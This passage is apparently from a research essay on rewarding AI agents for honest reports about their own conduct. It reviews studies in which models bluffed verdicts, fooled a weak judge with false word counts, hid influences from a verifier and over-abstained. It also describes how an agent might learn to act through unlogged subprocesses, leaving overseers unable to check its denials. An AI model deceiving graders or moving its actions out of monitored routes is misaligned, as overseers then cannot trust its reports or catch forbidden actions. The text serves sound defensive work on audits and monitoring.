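| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

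No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any condition. Three code runs at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6 ended undecided, with honesty between 39% and 58%. Most entries in the table come from a single run, and the gap between the two code entries is wide, so the results support the threshold but don't locate it precisely.

### Why some runs recover

Honesty survived in two of the conditions slightly below the threshold because training can raise p. A grader that rewards only working counterexamples also trains the model to write better ones. Just below the threshold, bluffs replace honest attempts while the remaining honest attempts improve. Honesty recovers if pr exceeds b before the honest attempts disappear.

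To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checked reward with one that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both had the same expected reward at the start, but the random reward gave the model no incentive to improve.

There were four runs of each kind on the easier puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95. In the checked runs, honesty fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four random-pay runs, honesty fell to 1% or less. The success rate on fresh puzzles in the checked runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Most of that rise was real improvement, since the models kept attempting puzzles of about the same difficulty.

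A developer cannot count on this recovery. At 0.93, only one of two checked runs on the easier puzzles survived. On the harder puzzles at 0.92, three checked runs ended between 20% and 47%, and both code models collapsed at 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov had recorded a forecast beforehand that gave each checked run on the harder puzzles at most a 13% chance of surviving.

A second effect works against honesty early in training, because rewarding the verdict "correct" on sound programs also encourages that verdict on faulty ones. In the two code models, a training update on sound programs shifted the verdict on faulty programs almost as much as an update on other faulty programs did.

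This pull fades once the model gives the same verdict on a correct program in every attempt, because the rewards in the group are then equal. Bottman and Oblomkov call the pull's strength κ. They show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty when pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, with p weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. For the code models, 1 + κ started at about 2.1 in terms of the unweighted p. With pr/b at 1.25, the Qwen coder's honesty fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped that run early would have concluded that the reward taught bluffing.

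These two effects suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it later. The large reward raises p and gives the pull from the other programs time to fade. The developer can reduce the reward once the trained model's success rate is high enough that pr/b would still exceed 1. On the easier puzzles, one model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95 stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the reduction.

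On the harder puzzles, the generous phase was the training that rewarded only valid proofs. Three runs that started from the resulting model stayed at least 67% honest at a reward equivalent to 0.92 for the original model. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test the schedule on code.

### When honesty pays too much

A large reward for answering "buggy" can also lead models to give that answer for correct programs. At a ratio of 2, both code models called correct programs correct about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen coder did so for only 45% of them, down from 80%, and Phi for 52%, down from 74%. Calling a correct program buggy could never earn a reward, but the models learned to do it because the same answer was rewarded so highly on faulty programs.

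A false accusation in these experiments corresponds to a false confession by an agent. Based on the payoff table, verifying admissions should remove the incentive to confess falsely, since an innocent agent has nothing for the grader to verify. But a high reward still produced false accusations in these experiments, even though the grader verified every counterexample. The reward for a true admission therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

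Bottman and Oblomkov also prove that a reward based only on what the grader can see can guarantee a reward for at most one of two opposite verdicts. The argument applies to denials and admissions, assuming that a verified report receives a higher reward than an unverified one.

1. A guilty agent can gain by bluffing only if an unverified denial earns more than an unverified admission. Otherwise it would do better to admit the action and offer evidence that might succeed.
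2. An innocent agent that can sometimes prove its denial gains by confessing only if an unverified admission earns more than an unverified denial.
3. These two conditions contradict each other, so at most one of the bluffs can pay.

If both unverified reports receive the same reward, neither bluff raises the agent's reward, which supports giving each report 0. The training that rewarded only valid proofs worked this way, and honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout.

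In those puzzles, however, the model could prove either verdict. If nobody can prove a denial, giving it zero reward creates another problem. Both verdicts on a correct program would then earn nothing, so correct programs would no longer teach the model to answer "correct", while faulty ones would still teach it to call programs faulty. In a run that came close to testing this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen coder on faulty programs alone, and within 30 steps the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero.

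An agent that earns points for verified admissions and nothing for unverifiable denials might similarly start confessing to things it didn't do. A developer could counter this by including runs in which the agent did nothing wrong and the records are complete enough to confirm its denial, so that true denials earn points too.

### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that always answers "it follows" might have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted the probe to separate puzzles where the statement follows from those where it doesn't. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles.

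Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of the puzzles where the statement didn't follow had shifted towards "it follows", so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them. The distinction was still present inside the models but no longer appeared in their answers, so "bluff" describes those answers better than "mistake".

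This gives some hope of detecting bluffs that no log can refute, but a probe can only find information that the model represents, and an agent that was told nothing about its subprocess's traffic has no such information in its activations. The evidence also comes from a single synthetic task, and because the scores shifted, a developer who relied on the old cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs.

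### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Other experiments give a fixed reward when a model declines to answer. "I don't know" is then the claim that is always rewarded, and collapse means the model claims ignorance of things it knows. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention x. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives b = 1 + x and r = 2. Answering therefore gets a higher average reward than abstaining if 2p/(1 + x) is above 1, where p is how often the model is right when it answers.

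Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied x for two models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They trained each model on about 8,000 examples and tested it on about 100. The table shows their results on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The ratio is calculated here from each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer before training, which was 48% for Granite and 71% for Qwen.

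| Model | Reward for abstaining | Ratio | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.5 | 1.92 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 1.28 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 0.96 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 2.82 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 1.88 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 1.41 | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
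| Qwen | 0.3 | 1.09 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite mostly stopped answering in the two settings where the ratio is below 1, and neither model did so in the other six. With so few test questions, the percentages could be off by several points, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise. A reward of 0 did no harm to the model that was right more than half the time when it answered, but it badly hurt the other, which was right half the time or less.

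The same comparison helps explain why two studies reached opposite conclusions about rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Wei and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. It abstained on the other 24%. When training scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, Llama got more questions right (60.3%) but also more wrong (39.5%), and it almost never abstained.

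*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three rewards with the same two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Llama's correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%, and it abstained on 53.6% of questions. Qwen's fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83.0%. Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the questions it answered in the first study and 41% in the second, so its ratios were 1.06 and 0.82. Qwen's ratio in the second study was 0.68. These averages are only a rough guide, because a model that recognises hard questions can abstain on those and answer the rest.

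Gao and colleagues trace the excess to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups favour abstention and were common early in training. In one run with 64 questions per update, Llama soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so they provided no signal for further training.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The largest safe penalty for a wrong answer, according to the threshold, was 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

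Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave truthfulness scores of 30.8, 37.2 and 34.7, and they concluded that 0 was best. But their score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it gives an abstention the same value, 0, as the winning reward does. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 would score about 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The result supports matching the reward to the value the developer places on an abstention, which need not be 0.

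A reward can also fail because the model never gives the report that the reward is meant to encourage. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, and Jha and colleagues found that the rate was zero after reinforcement learning with x = −0.25. When Gao and colleagues first trained Llama purely for accuracy, it stopped abstaining altogether, so a second phase that rewarded abstention had no examples to reinforce. An agent that never says "I cannot tell" or never admits a forbidden action would likewise need examples of such reports before rewards could teach it when to give them.

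### From abstentions to denials

The abstention experiments test the reward for "I don't know", an answer the model chooses to give. Their results are relevant to the reward for "I cannot tell", which is a separate entry in the payoff table from u, the reward for an unverifiable denial. An agent whose denial is unverifiable has made a definite claim, and the grader has found that it can't be verified. The success of a zero reward in Wei and colleagues' study is therefore not evidence for setting u to 0. The b in the code experiments is a closer match, because it is a reward for a definite claim that hasn't been checked.

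All of these studies used questions with known answers, and most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers could therefore count how many bluffs were rewarded, which a developer can't do when no record shows what the agent did.

Gao and colleagues' remedy depends on known answers in another way. If any answer in a group is correct, they treat the question as answerable and penalise abstentions in that group. Otherwise, they reward abstentions. After two-stage training with this rule, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. The rule works because every answer in a group is to the same question, which has one true answer. When an agent attempts a task eight times, it may upload the customer file in one run and not in the other seven. Confirming a denial in one run therefore doesn't show whether the next run's denial is true, or whether the agent in that run could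 have known.

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that trains an agent on grades of "confirmed", "refuted" and "unverifiable" for its own denials, though one may exist. Related systems each lack part of this design. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to answer with the labels "support", "refute" and "not enough info", but the model is a fact-checker judging other people's claims. *AgentLTL* (2026) bases an agent's rewards on its tool calls and final answer, and doesn't separately grade what the agent says it did. A grading prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives −1 both to claims that a source contradicts and to specific details that the source doesn't mention, which amounts to setting u to −1.

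OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest experiment, which trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write "confessions". After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this report, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model obeyed, so the share of actual violations it failed to admit is higher.

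The judge that scores these reports has no list of the true violations. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty still earns more reward on average if the judge verifies a true admission more often than it accepts a lie. If a verified admission and an accepted lie earn equal rewards, this is the same threshold as before, pr/b = 1, except that the lie now succeeds only some of the time.

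In one test, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool a weak judge by adding false word counts in brackets. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

That violation was visible in the text the judge was reading, so the judge could check it once the model pointed it out. An unlogged upload from the sandbox might leave nothing to check, and the judge might then verify true admissions too rarely for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. The judge also had no separate grade for unverifiable reports. Barak and colleagues counted reports in which the model said it was unsure, but only when they evaluated the trained model.

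The results do give some reassurance about innocent agents. When the model hadn't misbehaved, it usually said so or didn't raise the subject, and training changed this little. Most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent would be in the same position if its test suite sent out a file without the agent's knowledge, because a reward for honesty can't make it report something it never observed.

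## When the agent's conduct decides what can be checked

In most of the experiments above, the researchers decided which answers the grader could check. In an ordinary run, the agent's own actions partly decide this. If the agent sends a file through the tool gateway, it leaves a log entry, but if its helper program sends the file, there may be no entry. Leaving unverifiable denials out of training can therefore skew the sample of denials that remain and teach the agent to act where its actions aren't logged.

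### A skewed sample of denials

Statisticians ask why a value is missing before deciding whether to ignore the gap. A grade is missing at random if the chance of losing it depends only on things the developer can see, such as the length of the task. It is missing not at random if that chance also depends on the grade itself, which here is whether the denial is true.

If a recorder crashes in one run out of five regardless of what the agent does, dropping those runs shrinks the sample but doesn't distort it. If the recorder crashes more often on long tasks, and agents also make more false denials on long tasks, dropping the runs distorts the overall figure. The developer can correct this by comparing tasks of similar length. That correction doesn't work if, even among tasks of similar length, true and false denials can be checked against the logs at different rates.

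Denials are usually harder to confirm than to refute, because a single log entry can refute one, while confirming one requires a complete record of every route the agent could have used. Suppose 80 of 100 denials are true, the confirmation rate k is 0.3, and coverage c is 0.6.

| | Confirmed | Refuted | Unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True denials | 24 | 0 | 56 | 80 |
| False denials | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

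The grader scores 36 denials, of which 24 (67%) are true. Of the 64 denials that nobody could check, 56 (87.5%) are true. A developer who looked only at the scored denials would underestimate how truthful the agent is. In the sandbox, where k is 0, every scored denial would be false even if 99% of all denials were true.

### What a proper scoring rule then teaches

Under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, 1 − (Y − r)², an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its real belief. Here r is the stated probability that the denial is true, and Y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the real probability is p, the expected loss is

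p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the loss is smallest when r equals p.

Suppose the agent can't distinguish its true denials from its false ones, so the honest report is 0.8 every time. If training scores only the 36 settled denials, p in the formula becomes 0.67. Reporting 0.8 then earns 0.760 on average, and reporting 0.67 earns 0.778. The scoring rule correctly rewards the report that fits the settled denials, so the agent learns to report 0.67, which is too low for its denials as a whole.

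The developer can correct this by weighting each confirmed denial by 1/k and each refuted one by 1/c, as described earlier. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. With weights of 1/0.3 and 1/0.6, the 24 confirmed denials count as 80 and the 12 refuted ones as 20, so the best report is 0.8 again.

A proof from the neighbouring field of off-policy evaluation supports the method. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made in one way to estimate how well another way would have worked. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) shows that the usual estimates remain valid when the reason for missing rewards can safely be ignored, but become biased when it depends on the rewards themselves. A weighted estimate removes the bias as the data grow.

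The correction is only as good as the two rates. The table applies different estimates of them to the same 36 scored denials.

| Estimated k | Estimated c | Confirmed count as | Refuted count as | Share that appears true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 80 | 13.3 | 86% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Only the ratio of the rates affects the result, so an error that halves both of them cancels out.

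A different problem is that small rates make the estimate imprecise. Among 1,000 denials, 800 of them true, a k of 0.3 gives an estimate of 800 with a standard error of about 43. If k is 0.01, the grader confirms only about eight denials, each of which counts as 100, and the standard error rises to about 280. If k is 0, as in the sandbox, weighting can't help.

The developer can estimate c with seeded tests, but estimating k requires runs in which the developer knows from a better source that the agent did nothing. An average can also hide differences the agent knows about. For example, a c of 0.6 might combine near-perfect coverage of the gateway with no coverage of subprocesses. Weighting would restore the overall figure, but it couldn't teach the agent anything about false denials in runs where it used a subprocess.

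If the rates are unknown, other evidence may help. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study rewards whose chance of going missing depends on their size, even among cases with the same state and action. They use later states as "shadow variables", which are related to the missing reward but, once the reward and the other recorded facts are fixed, unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. When an agent denies sending data, a customer's later complaint about a leak might serve as a shadow variable, but only if leaks through unrecorded routes led to complaints as often as leaks through recorded ones.

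### Reports that influence the checking

The weights also assume that the agent's wording doesn't affect which reports the grader investigates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, examine what happens when it does. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of an input had influenced their answers. A verifier could test a part by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changed, but it could test only a limited number of parts.

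If the verifier tests the parts that the model calls most important, the model can avoid losing points by reporting that nothing was important. Even an accurate report loses some points when tested, because the measured influence is noisy with only a few changes per part. The Brier score is strictly proper when the choice of what to test is independent of the report, but not under this rule.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small guaranteed chance of testing every part, whatever the report says, makes truthful reporting better than reporting nothing. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully according to the testing rule. This shows that models can follow this incentive when it is explained to them, which is easier than discovering it through training.

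A grader makes the same mistake if it investigates only admissions or hesitant denials, because a firm denial such as "I sent no data" then gets the least scrutiny. The grader should therefore choose some reports to check at random.

### Acting where nobody is recording

Weighting can correct what the agent learns to report, but it doesn't remove the incentive to choose an unrecorded route. Suppose a refuted denial carries a penalty of L and an unverifiable one carries no penalty. An agent that sends a forbidden file through the gateway and then denies it will probably be penalized, whereas an agent that sends it by subprocess and denies it won't.

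This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. An agent might at first choose between the two routes for convenience. Training would penalise the gateway runs but not the subprocess runs, so over many updates a growing share of the remaining forbidden transfers would be unrecorded.

Coverage would fall at the same time, and a developer using the old weights would miss the change. Suppose the agent still makes 20 false denials in every 100, but c has dropped from 0.6 to 0.15. The grader now refutes three of them, and a developer who still weights by 1/0.6 counts these as five. With the 80 weighted true denials, the agent would appear to be truthful in 94% of its denials, up from 80%, although its actual rate of false denials hasn't changed.

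The payoff table gives the agent one incentive to stay on the recorded routes, because leaving them forfeits its chance of earning 1 for a confirmed denial. If k is 0.3, that chance is worth 0.3, so an agent that leaves to take a forbidden shortcut worth 1 is still 0.7 better off. In the sandbox, k is already 0, so the agent gives up nothing by leaving.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has a formal model of this situation. In a Markov decision process, the field's standard model, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, which the agent's actions can change. The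 environment produces a reward at every step, but the agent may receive only a symbol meaning "unobserved".

The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it does not observe, minus any costs of monitoring. A household robot that spills water when its owner is out has still done something bad. Parisi and colleagues stress that such an agent should not avoid the monitor or damage a sensor to escape negative feedback.

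An example with three places, A, B and C, illustrates the difficulty. A round trip between A and B earns 2 in one direction and loses 10 in the other, while a round trip between B and C earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0. The agent can ask for monitoring at each step without penalty. If it counts unobserved rewards as 0, it can ask for monitoring only on the step that earns 2 and conclude that the trip between A and B is worth 2, when each trip actually loses 8.

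The researchers then compared several learning rules on a grid of nine squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping on a penalty square, and −0.2 for each monitored step. One version had no penalty squares, and in another the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off.

| Treatment of an unobserved reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To cross penalty squares unmonitored and seek monitoring for the goal |
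| Leave it out of the update | To pay for monitoring at every step, and to move at random when the button was off |
| Replace it with the average reward seen for that state and action | To avoid penalties and reach the goal with as little monitoring as possible |

The last rule found the best policy in all three versions. Parisi and colleagues prove that it always will in a finite problem with enough exploration, provided that the agent can reach every combination of states from every other, every environment reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

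The first two rows correspond to giving unverifiable denials a zero and to excluding them. Exclusion avoids rewarding bluffs, but here it produced an agent that performed well only when observed. The third rule is harder to apply to denials. The agent on the grid always knows which action it took and lacks only the reward, whereas a grader with no record of the subprocess doesn't know what the action was, so it can't look up an average reward for it. Still, if training on recorded runs teaches the agent that sending the customer file is bad, it may also refrain when nobody is recording.

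Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this kind of transfer with neural networks. Their simulated robot earned a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and lost points for overwatering or spilling water. It saw these rewards only in the left half of a room. A network learned from that half to predict rewards, and the robot, trained on those predictions, watered plants about equally well in both halves.

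The researchers then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for watering one. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different. Transfer worked for familiar acts in an unmonitored place but failed for an act that was penalized only there.

A cautious version of the robot trained 500 reward predictors and chose a policy that did well under the worst of ten sampled from them. It watered one unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot, which had watered that plant about four times per episode, and it watered familiar plants in the unmonitored half slightly more. These experiments took place on a ten-by-ten grid, so they are weak evidence about language models in a sandbox.

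### Rewards that nobody can ever see

If some reward is never visible, the agent may be unable to learn the best policy, because two worlds that differ only in that reward look identical to it. In the theory, such problems are called unsolvable. The extreme case is called hopeless, where any policy could be the best one, for example because the monitor never shows any reward.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a more modest goal in these cases. If the agent has searched long enough for a reward without ever seeing it, it assumes the reward has the worst possible value and plans accordingly. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but nobody ever sees which. The agent assumes the third path leads to a snake and takes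 the gold, even if the treasure is there.

Their algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. It also learned when an active monitor showed the reward only 5% of the time, though more slowly. They prove an upper limit on the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of this cautious goal. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large at 5% as at 100%. For a simpler problem, they show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence. The method counts visits to each state, so it works only where the states can be listed, which rules out the text that language models read and write.

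Finding hidden rewards also means seeking information that doesn't look worth getting. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent, which assumes that anything untested is valuable, never presses the button. It collects the nearby coin forever, because nothing it sees corrects its guess. Their solution is to make the agent regularly visit whatever it has tried least. A developer must similarly decide whether to do instrumented runs, which cost money each time and usually reveal nothing.

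### Random, fully instrumented runs

A developer can select a small share of runs at random before they start and record every known route in them. Random selection doesn't depend on what the agent does or says. If the records are complete, the developer can tell whether each denial in these runs is true, and in the earlier example 80% of them will be true on average. A proper score applied only to these runs therefore rewards the honest report without any weights.

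With an audit rate m of 0.05, 10,000 runs yield 500 audited runs, enough to estimate the share of true denials to within about 3.5 percentage points. The developer can also check how often the ordinary logs alone would have shown whether these denials were true, which gives new estimates of k and c as the agent's conduct changes.

The same runs can deter concealment. Let g be the agent's net gain from acting on an unrecorded route, after subtracting any reward it gives up. If an audit always detects the action and leads to a penalty P, the expected penalty is mP, so concealment doesn't pay if

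P ≥ g/m.

For g = 1 and m = 0.05, the penalty must be at least 20. If audits catch only 80% of concealed actions, it must be at least 25. If audits catch every concealed action and a caught agent also loses its gain, 19 is enough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the condition with a lost gain for an agent that proposes actions to an auditor. When honest and misleading reports take the same effort to prepare, the probability of detection multiplied by the sum of the gain and the penalty must be at least the gain.

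Economists have long weighted a penalty by the chance of incurring it. Becker did this for crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and Allingham and Sandmo did it for tax evasion in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Townsend studied audits as part of a contract between a firm that knows the return on its project and an outside investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. If audits must follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles a bond. The firm pays a fixed sum when its return is high enough, and the investor audits only when the firm reports a return too low to pay that sum.

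Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than the fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, a firm that falsely reports a low return is always audited and loses everything. Since this is much worse than telling the truth, the investor can audit low reports slightly less often without making lies attractive, and the saving can benefit both sides. If there is no limit on how severe penalties can be, audits can be made extremely rare, but some chance of an audit must remain because otherwise a lie carries no risk.

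An auditor can ask for a firm's books after reading its report, but a developer can only record a subprocess's traffic during the run. The developer therefore has to choose which runs to record before they start, which also prevents the agent's report from influencing the choice.

*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) analyses audits whose rate is likewise fixed in advance and independent of the report. Such audits keep reports truthful only if the commitment to the rate is credible, the fines can be collected and the verification is reliable. The paper also adds a safety margin, so that lying still brings a net loss if the gain from it was slightly underestimated. In the example, a penalty of 22 would cover a gain of up to 1.1.

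In training, a penalty affects the agent only through the update. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty can stop mattering, as shown earlier, and the calculation above fails. The agent must also be unable to tell audited runs from the others. Otherwise, it can behave well in those runs alone, and the effective audit rate for the rest is zero.

### Why rare, large penalties work badly

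The formula treats a penalty of 100 in one run out of 100 as equal to a penalty of 2 in every second run, but the two are very different for a learning algorithm. The last column gives the probability that a group of eight concealed runs contains no audited run.

| Audit rate | Penalty needed if g = 1 | All eight escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4% |

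Suppose an audit catches one of eight concealed runs, the penalty is 20, and all other rewards are 0. The group average is then −2.5, so the caught run gets an advantage of −17.5 and the other seven each get +2.5. This update makes the caught run much less likely but reinforces seven others that did the same thing. The effects balance correctly only over many groups.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training a small model to write answers that would score highly on a reward model that takes little compute to run. In randomly chosen cases, an audit replaced that score with one from better reward models and fined the answer for any amount by which the original score exceeded the new one beyond a set tolerance. They kept the product of the audit rate and the fine at 1. The win rate is how often other models preferred the trained model's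 answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Audit rate | Fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, heavy fines barely improved on no audits. The most negative advantage under them was −28.7, compared with −7.5 under frequent, mild fines, so a few fined answers dominated the updates. Audits at 5% without fines raised the win rate only to 68.0%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from deterrence, not from the better scores alone.

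The researchers also tried auditing answers whose scores looked suspicious. Per audit, this worked about as well as choosing answers at random. The number of answers just below the threshold for suspicion was 3.7% higher than expected, compared with 0.1% higher under random audits. This suggests the model may have learned to stay below the threshold, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The experiment tested the quality of written answers and involved no logs, denials or concealed actions, so it supports frequent, moderate penalties in general but not any particular rate for agents.

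### Whether penalties produce false admissions

Large penalties might also lead agents to confess to things they didn't do, if the agents are unsure of the facts or the audit makes mistakes. A sound audit never refutes a true denial, so an agent that is certain of its innocence risks nothing. If an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its subprocess sent the file, an audit rate of 0.05 and a penalty of 20 give its denial an expected penalty of 0.05. That makes "I cannot tell" the better report, as it should be. But if the audit wrongly refutes 1% of the true denials it checks, an innocent agent that knows the facts still loses 0.01 on average by denying.

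An agent in doubt still has no reason to confess falsely if an unchecked admission scores no higher than "I cannot tell", as recommended earlier. But when Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for each influence that a model reported and the verifier tested, a model could increase its reward by claiming influences that didn't exist. Developers can encourage false confessions in the same way if they reward every admission that leads to an investigation, whatever the investigation finds.

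A more likely problem is that the agent will say "I cannot tell" too often. One of the reward models in Wang and colleagues' study favoured displays of diligence over definite answers. Models trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. An agent that learns to avoid every risky denial would be just as useless to the person who assigned the task, so the developer also needs runs in which the agent can earn a reward for a true denial.

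### Charging for the unrecorded route

A developer can instead penalize the agent for leaving the instrumented scope, whatever it reports afterwards, as long as the departure itself is visible. In the sandbox, the harness logs the command that starts the test suite, even though nothing logs what the suite's helper program sends. A penalty f for starting a program with unrecorded network access would leave the agent nothing to gain from concealment if f is at least g. This penalty applies in every such run, so it adds far less noise than a penalty of 20 in one run out of 20.

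Charges and audits can also share the work. Concealment then doesn't pay if

f + mP ≥ g.

With g = 1, m = 0.05 and f = 0.5, the penalty can fall from 20 to 10.

The penalty must apply to the agent's conduct and not to its denial, since penalizing unverifiable denials would push even innocent agents towards claiming ignorance. A penalty for the route the agent took doesn't affect what it chooses to report, because the penalty is the same whether the agent denies the transfer, admits it or says that it can't tell.

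The strongest objection is that most unrecorded actions are legitimate. Suppose that running the test suite raises the expected task reward by 0.3. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent will stop testing its code, and the developer will get worse work in order to prevent something that rarely happens. Assuming the worst has the same drawback in Kazemipour and colleagues' example, where the agent might be passing up treasure.

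The developer can avoid much of this loss by offering a recorded way to do the same work. In Parisi and colleagues' grid, the agent could ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. A harness could similarly let the agent run the test suite behind a network recorder. If the recorder slows the work enough to reduce an honest agent's reward by 0.05, the agent still gains 0.25 from testing. The penalty of 0.5 then applies only to an agent that declines the recorder.

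If no recorded alternative exists, it is better to audit the unrecorded route more often than to penalize the agent for using it. The harness could attach a recorder to one in five launches of such programs and one in 50 of other runs. The audit rate would then depend on the agent's conduct but not on its report. The developer knows both rates and can use them to weight the audited runs. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how to set such rates when every audit uses resources, and assumes that agents will respond in whichever way is worst for the auditor. That assumption is sensible here because a rate chosen for an agent's current behavior may be too low once training has changed that behavior.

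### Adding a recorder

Permanently logging the route that the logs now miss changes the incentive most directly. If a recorder at the sandbox's exit catches 95% of transfers by subprocess, the penalty needed for g = 1 drops from 20 to about 1.05. The recorder also raises c for false denials and, if its record is complete enough, lets the grader confirm true ones. The drawbacks are storage, engineering time, slower runs and privacy risks from what the recorder captures. These are easier to justify on a route that agents use often or that would be especially tempting to misuse. Random audits suit routes where permanent recording is too burdensome.

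An agent that loses reward by using subprocesses may learn to use another route that is logged less completely, so the developer has to repeat the audits after each change. Even a fully instrumented run records only the routes that its designers thought of. On any other route, the probability of seeing the reward is zero, a case classed as unsolvable in the framework of monitored Markov decision processes. No penalty or charge can help there, however large, because nobody would see the agent leave the recorded routes.
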